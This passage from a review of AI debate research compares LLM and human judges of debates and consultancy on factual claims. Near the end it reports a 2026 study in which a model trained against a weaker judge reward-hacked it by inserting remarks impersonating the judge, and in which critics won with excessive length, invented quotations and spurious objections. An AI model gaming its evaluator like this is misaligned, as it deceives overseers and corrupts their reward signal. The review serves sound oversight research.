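It is less clear that people would need the second debater as much. The advantage of having one depends on how readily the judge believes a lone adviser, and people and GPT-4-Turbo differed most on this in Khan et al. The closest human evidence is the sandwiching trial by Bowman and colleagues, which Kenton and colleagues liken to open consultancy. Its participants were more accurate than the chat model they questioned, which suggests that they rejected at least some of the model's wrong answers. So $a+b-1$ may well be above zero for people without debate.

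### Traits of LLM judges that people may not share

Several of the study's disappointing results may come from the way language models judge. For example, the AI judges often showed position bias, the tendency to prefer an answer because it comes first or second, and they showed it more strongly in debate than with the other methods. Position bias hardly affected people in Khan et al.

Kenton and colleagues found that putting the answers in random order was enough to deal with position bias, and that testing both orders did not significantly change average accuracy. Randomising stops the bias from systematically favouring the correct or the wrong answer, but the bias can still lower accuracy. If a judge would otherwise be right 80% of the time but picks the first answer regardless in one debate out of ten, its accuracy falls to $0.9\times0.8+0.1\times0.5=0.77$. Since the bias was stronger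 in debate, it could have hidden a few points of debate's benefit over the unaided baseline, and the measured benefits were small enough for that to matter.

The judges may also have favoured models from their own family. Both Gemini judges gave GPT-3.5 lower ratings as a debater than its general ability would suggest, and Kenton and colleagues suspect that this preference was the reason. *Play Favorites* (2025) later found such a preference in GPT and Claude judges but not in Llama or Mistral ones. The preference is hard to measure because the answer from the judge's own family may really be better, as *Who Judges Matters* (2026) notes in its review of this research.

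If a judge favors models from its own family, this helps neither side when two copies of one model debate, but it could make the judge more credulous in consultancy. Three of the four judges were Google models, as was the consultant, so this preference might explain some of debate's lead over consultancy, though the study did not test this.

Surprisingly, telling the judges to reason step by step before answering either made no difference or made them less accurate. Kenton and colleagues suggest that weak judges rely on their own reasoning instead of the better reasoning in the debate. People might do this too, since confident amateurs can reject good advice in favor of their own reasoning.

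Kenton and colleagues also suspect that the judges' training put debate at a disadvantage. Developers train chat models to answer questions and choose training methods partly by scores on question-answering benchmarks, so the models are less used to weighing two opposed arguments. If so, the comparison between debate and the unaided baseline partly reflects how much practice the judges have had at each task. Arnesen and colleagues later improved a judge by fine-tuning it on human verdicts, but only on stories with an information gap, so we can't tell whether the same training would improve debate on mathematics or logic.

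The best evidence that the judges were at fault comes from 24 debates that Gemini Pro 1.5 judged wrongly, which Kenton and colleagues read in full. Twelve were PrOntoQA puzzles, which require simple deductions from stated premises such as "Fae is a cat". In 11 of these, the judge made a logical error, often after the honest debater had correctly pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument. A careful person could probably have checked the point and reached the right verdict. The other twelve came from TruthfulQA, where people might not have done better. In six of these, the dishonest debater exploited an ambiguous question, and in another, nobody could have decided without looking something up.

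A failure with LLM judges is therefore weak evidence that people would fail. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., 2026) later reported that debate made people more accurate but had mixed effects on models. Success with LLM judges can also mislead. A model trained on a lot of chemistry may be able to follow a technical exchange about a GPQA question that most people could not, and its accuracy would then make debate look more useful to human judges than it is.

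### Better proxies or more people

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that they used neither human judges nor superhuman AI. They call it a "key uncertainty" whether people will be able to follow and accurately judge a superhuman AI's arguments. Running more tasks and model calls does not reduce this uncertainty, because none of them involve a person. The team also did not train the debaters to debate, and the debaters' earlier training to be honest may have made them worse at defending wrong answers.

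The DeepMind team nevertheless planned to keep using LLM judges. Shah and colleagues thought the debaters' arguments were quite good but the models were bad at judging them, so the team was looking into training LLM judges to be better proxies for human judges. They then planned to train the debaters and check whether the shortfalls disappeared.

Nearly two years later, Shah and Farquhar (2026) wrote in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that most of the team's work on overseeing stronger AI systems went into debate experiments it had not yet published. In August, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) followed with a training study, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, but they used an unchanged, publicly available Gemini model as the judge, not one trained to imitate people.

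Julian Michael drew a different lesson from the 2024 results. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, he called debate's lack of benefit on tasks like GPQA and MMLU "a little bit disappointing". He blamed the models' debating as well as their judging, so he wanted many people involved. He expected debate to need as much investment as companies already put into RLHF.

Some evidence supports each diagnosis. The PrOntoQA transcripts support the DeepMind team's, since the honest debater often found the flaw and the judge missed it. Khan and colleagues' failed trials without hidden text support Michael's, since debaters with the wrong answer often gave up. The two plans overlap in practice, because a proxy for human judges has to learn from human verdicts. Almost all the verdicts available in 2024 were about QuALITY stories, so people would have to judge debates in mathematics, code or science before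 a proxy could learn to.

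## Tests of whether AI judges respond to debate as people do (2025 and 2026)

The most direct way to test whether an LLM judge can stand in for a human one is to give both the same questions and compare their responses. Two recent studies did this with factual claims, on which the judges already had opinions. Earlier experiments had used stories that were new to the judges.

### COVID-19 claims

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. These participants judged whether claims about the disease were true, such as whether homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. GPT-4o made all the arguments and could cite reference sources, and the judges could ask it questions. Each judge answered before and after seeing the arguments, so every session has its own unaided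 baseline.

Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 consultancies. Final accuracy was therefore ten points higher with debate than with consultancy, the same gap as in both earlier human studies. The gap was 15 points among people with mainstream views and 5 points among sceptics, for whom it was not statistically significant.

We calculate from Rahman and colleagues' session counts that these people agreed with a lone consultant 73% of the time. They accepted 84% of the correct consultants and rejected only 37% of the wrong ones. The AI's incentive to answer correctly, $a+b-1$ in the earlier notation, is therefore $0.84+0.37-1=0.21$. In debate, the correct side won 70.1% of the time and the wrong side 29.9%, which gives an incentive of 0.40. The people were about as credulous as untrained GPT-4-Turbo, which agreed with the consultants in Arnesen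 and colleagues' study 72% of the time. The judges whom Khan and colleagues trained for a week did better, perhaps partly because of the training.

LLM judges then evaluated the same claims. With debate, GPT-4o scored 69.8% and Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, scored 70.7%, almost exactly the human figure. Debate beat consultancy with every kind of judge, but its 19-point lead with Qwen was nearly twice its lead with human judges. As in Khan et al., the results from AI judges matched the human ranking of the methods but not the size of debate's lead.

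Rahman and colleagues also measured how often GPT-4o and the human judge reached the same verdict. Valentine had described this for the New York transcripts without giving figures. The two agreed in 67.9% of debates and 52.2% of consultancies. If they made their mistakes independently, their accuracies would produce agreement in about 58% of debates ($0.701\times0.698+0.299\times0.302$). So the model shares some of the human judges' mistakes in debate, though the excess agreement is only ten points and may come from a few claims that are hard for everyone. In consultancy, agreement was only slightly above the 50% expected from coin flips.

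The team tried to make GPT-4o more human by giving it a persona, a description of a particular participant's age, education, politics and beliefs about COVID-19. Agreement with that participant rose to 64.7% in consultancy, but in debate it was 66.1%, no better than without the persona. Accuracy in debate rose to 77.3%, or 78.5% if the debaters also knew the persona. Rahman and colleagues take this as a sign that persona judges could supervise advanced models well. The judges were less successful as imitations of the participants, who scored only 70.1%.

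### Did people correct themselves while models did not?

Carro and colleagues ran the largest comparison so far and reached a less favourable conclusion about LLM judges. They wrote 100 pairs, each with one true and one false statement, about ten developments in science and technology, such as nuclear fusion and mirror-image molecules. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides over three rounds, with up to 100 words per turn. The debaters had no text that was hidden from the judges, so their advantage was in knowledge and skill at arguing.

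In one debate, one debater defended the true statement that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The other had to say that the government had only funded research and given up. A rule of the experiment also required this second debater to maintain throughout that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft, although Concorde entered service in 1976.

Across five versions of the experiment, 507 people each judged a single debate or consultancy. The main result comes from the 92 people who, working alone, answered the same question before and after reading a debate. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = .028 after correction for multiple tests). Among 80 people in consultancy, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

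The 16-point gain probably overstates the benefit. This group began below chance, while the other groups began between 50% and 52%. If some of its members were guessing and were unlucky the first time, guessing again would tend to bring the group's accuracy back towards 50% even without a debate. Two further groups, of 127 and 105 people, read debates and answered again before discussing them with others. Their gains were 11 and 4 points, neither significant after correction. Across all 324 readers, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. Of these readers, 58 switched from a wrong answer to the right one and 25 did the reverse, which is good evidence that debate helped, by about ten points.

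The evidence that debate beats consultancy is weaker here than in the earlier human studies. Final accuracy was nine points higher in the main debate group than in consultancy, with a standard error of about eight points.

The eight LLM judges differed widely in accuracy when the researchers had not assigned them any belief. This table shows those accuracies next to the main human result.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | p |
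|---|---|---|---|
| People (92) | 41.3% | 57.6% | .028 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | .044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | .16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | .068 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4% | 62.8% | .17 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.2% | 58.6% | .48 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | < .01 |

The paper's title says that humans correct their judgments through debate but weaker AI models do not. This is true of most of the AI judges, which got worse or stayed level. GPT-5.2 is an exception. It gained only 5.6 of a possible 15 points, but that means debate removed 37% of its errors, compared with 28% of the people's. Debate also removed 43% of Gemini 3 Flash's few errors, though that change could be due to chance.

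The AI judges were all "weaker" than Claude Opus 4.5 on general benchmarks, but even the small open models knew more about these questions than the people did. An LLM judge that starts at 85% accuracy is a poor stand-in for a person who starts near 50%, because debate can tell the person something new but mostly risks talking the model out of what it already knows. Carro and colleagues give a similar explanation for why their models gained less from debate than those in Khan et al., which could not have known the answers in advance.

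The three small models also favoured whichever side spoke first. Llama chose correctly in 83% of debates when the true side came first and 42% when it came second, and for Gemma the figures were 68% and 27%. Showing both orders, as in the 2024 studies, keeps the comparison fair, but we can then learn little from the average about how these judges weigh an argument. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no such effect when the team checked it with assigned beliefs, so its decline needs another explanation.

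Claude Sonnet 4 was also the only model that Carro and colleagues tested with consultancy. Its accuracy fell with consultancy too, from 84.4% to 76.6%, and did not differ significantly from its accuracy after debate. This is a counterexample to the ranking of debate and consultancy found elsewhere, but it comes from one model.

### Real beliefs and assigned ones

People in this experiment held true and false general beliefs in roughly equal numbers, partly because the researchers dropped some responses at random to balance the groups. To give the models a similar starting point, the researchers used system prompts to tell half of the model judges to hold the false belief and half to hold the true one. Accuracy before the debate then fell to between 50% and 54% for the five larger models.

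Two models improved significantly, GPT-4o from 53.8% to 60.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 50.3% to 60.1%. Gemini's gain was close to that of all 324 people who read debates, who rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, but splitting the judges by their starting belief shows that the resemblance is superficial.

| Judge | True general belief, before → after | False general belief, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| People (all 324) | 65% → 70% | 28% → 44% |
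| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% → 100% | 4% → 20% |
| GPT-4o | 90% → 95% | 18% → 27% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86% → 99% | 17% → 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91% → 93% | 13% → 8% |

The models applied their assigned beliefs far more rigidly than people apply theirs. A person who wrongly believes that quantum computers don't exist, for example, may still be right about a particular claim, or unsure of it. After the debate, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 held false beliefs even more firmly than before, while people with false beliefs gained 16 points.

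This experiment does not show that the models are more stubborn than people, because a judge that never changes its answer may only be playing its assigned role. The prompt told the models to answer authentically from the assigned perspective but also to revise it if the debate gave strong reasons. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that a model may treat these instructions as conflicting. GPT-5.2's results fit this explanation, since it improved without an assigned belief and got worse with a false one. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how hard it is to imitate a mistaken person than of how a mistaken model responds to argument.

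### Confidence and systematic error

Confidence also changed differently in people and models. After consultancy, people's average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, although their accuracy did not improve. Claude Sonnet 4's confidence fell after both consultancy and debate, even in groups whose accuracy rose. A test that used the model in place of people would therefore miss their overconfidence.

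*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) found a similar human error when no advocate was assigned. Participants received long answers from GPT-4, knew that it was right most of the time, and could check its claims online. They became more confident in the answers after researching them, including the wrong ones. In a separate experiment, reading arguments for both answers made people more accurate when the model was wrong, but gave no overall advantage.

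Recchia and colleagues also re-examined the sandwiching trial by Bowman and colleagues. On the exam questions, participants who talked to the model for more than one turn were less likely to answer correctly. Perhaps many successful participants answered the questions they already knew and deferred to the model on the rest. This strategy would score higher than either the person or the model alone without requiring anyone to spot a bad argument. Its advantage would shrink as models came to know everything their users know.

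Systematic errors by judges matter more than random ones. Carro and colleagues cite theoretical work by Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues showing that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and that juries may help if their members are diverse. In the human data, a majority vote of three judges was correct 62.5% of the time, and a vote weighted by confidence was correct 65.3% of the time. Panels of copies of Claude Sonnet 4 with assigned beliefs did not benefit significantly from the debate, since copies tend to make the same mistakes.

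### When debaters train against a weaker model

In the studies of COVID-19 and technology claims, the debaters were not trained on their judge's verdicts. Debaters that are trained on them have thousands of chances to find a judge's weaknesses. Kenton and colleagues studied such debaters in 2026, using mathematics problems. A model wrote a solution, a second copy of the model criticised it, and a weaker Gemini model judged whether the final answer was right. Each verdict rewarded one copy at the other's expense. For comparison, the researchers trained a model whose solutions went to the judge without criticism. They used the correct answers only to measure the results.

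Without a critic, the model learned to exploit the judge's errors instead of solving the problem (reward hacking). Its reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer, and the model's accuracy stayed near its peak. That peak was only slightly higher than without a critic, at 74.7% instead of 72.6%. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed 45% of the gap between that and training without a critic.

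By the end of training without a critic, almost all solutions contained remarks that impersonated the judge or the critic, such as a statement that the judge was convinced. A human judge is unlikely to mistake such a remark for her own opinion, though authoritative language and unexplained shortcuts might fool her as easily as an LLM judge. Part of the collapse that debate prevented may therefore be specific to LLM judges, and training with human judges might show a smaller benefit from debate or a different kind of collapse.

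Debate was also open to exploitation. In early trials the critic won almost every time by writing at great length, until the team limited critiques to 150 words. When the researchers weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning, the critic began inventing quotations and using capital letters. A rebuttal by the solution's author made the verdicts more reliable again, which is some of the better evidence that extra rounds are useful. Kenton and colleagues describe concurrent work on easier mathematics problems, where accuracy also improved but critics learned to win with spurious objections. They now think debaters will hack the judge by default unless the rules restrain them.

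They also have doubts about the analogy with people. Their judge and debaters have similar designs and training data, so a person facing a superhuman AI might fail in qualitatively different ways. But they add that developers may use each generation of models to judge the next. In that case the experiment tests the real arrangement on a small scale, and the LLM judge is no longer a substitute for a person. The experiment still doesn't show how people would know that the first judge in the chain deserved their trust.

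### What makes a judge benefit

For some purposes, it may be enough to know what a judge must be good at, whether or not it resembles a person. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports tests on programming problems and visual logic puzzles in which the judge sees the problem and the proposed answer. The critic may agree or disagree with that answer, so no model has to defend a position it rates as false. The measure was macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right answers and wrong ones.

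Debate improved this score by 7 to 16 points over consultancy in three of five debater-judge pairings and made no difference in the other two. Some of the capability gaps between debater and judge were large. On the logic puzzles, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% alone and its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5%, yet debate raised the judge's score by 14 points. Greenblatt and Valentine had wanted to run this kind of test in 2024 but lacked a suitable judge.

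In the pairings where debate helped, the critic was more discerning and the judge treated its objections as claims to check. In the other two, the judge checked the work much less often once a critic appeared, and instead summarised the disagreement. Five pairings are too few to separate the effect of these habits from that of general ability. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) later added mathematics problems in *When does debate help a weak judge?* and concluded that debate helps only if the judge is above some threshold of capability. Irving and Askell had guessed in 2019 that such a threshold might exist for people.

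Researchers could record whether human judges also test objections or simply note that the two sides disagree. If people test objections, a model that does the same would be a more plausible proxy for human judges than an equally accurate model that does not.

Generally capable models can still be poor judges. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), the best model matched experts' choices between safety research proposals 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026, two newer models scored close to chance and one scored below it.

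### Simulated human judges

Some plans for using debate depend on a good imitation of a human judge. In 2025, Marie Buhl and colleagues sketched a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe to use, for an AI that does research inside an AI company. Debate would train the AI to be honest, and a model that simulates human judgment would decide the debates. The simulated judge could be much less capable than the debaters because it would only have to match people in a limited field. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the safety case depends on debate supplying a trustworthy reward, and on assumptions about how training converges and whether debaters can hide flaws in arguments too complicated to untangle.

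A simulation of a human judge may fail on unfamiliar questions, because it learns from verdicts that people have already given, while the research it is meant to judge will be new. The only way to check whether it still answers a new question as a person would is to ask a person. Michael and colleagues had already wanted people to keep correcting an AI judge as the subjects it judges change. The persona experiment suggests that describing someone in a prompt is not enough to simulate them, even on familiar topics. Arnesen and colleagues did train on human verdicts, but they used only QuALITY stories.

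### Machine-checked mathematics as a test

People may soon be able to judge debates between AIs that surpass them, on questions with known answers. AI now proves theorems that experts had failed to prove for decades. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), OpenAI published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The proof came with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

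A proof checker could supply the correct answers that sandwiching experiments normally get from human experts. Researchers could take a step from a new proof and write a false version of it, then use Lean to check both the original step and a disproof of the false one. Two AIs would then debate which version is correct, with mathematicians from other fields and an LLM that has never seen the proof as judges. Repeating this with several generations of debaters would show whether human judges become more or less accurate as the debaters get stronger, and whether the LLM judge's accuracy changes in the same direction.

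Such a test would favour debate in one respect, because debaters can often narrow a mathematical dispute to a single small step that the judge can check, as in the prime-counting example of Irving and colleagues. Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive but wrong arguments to be harder to detect where no such objective check exists, which is where developers would most need the help.
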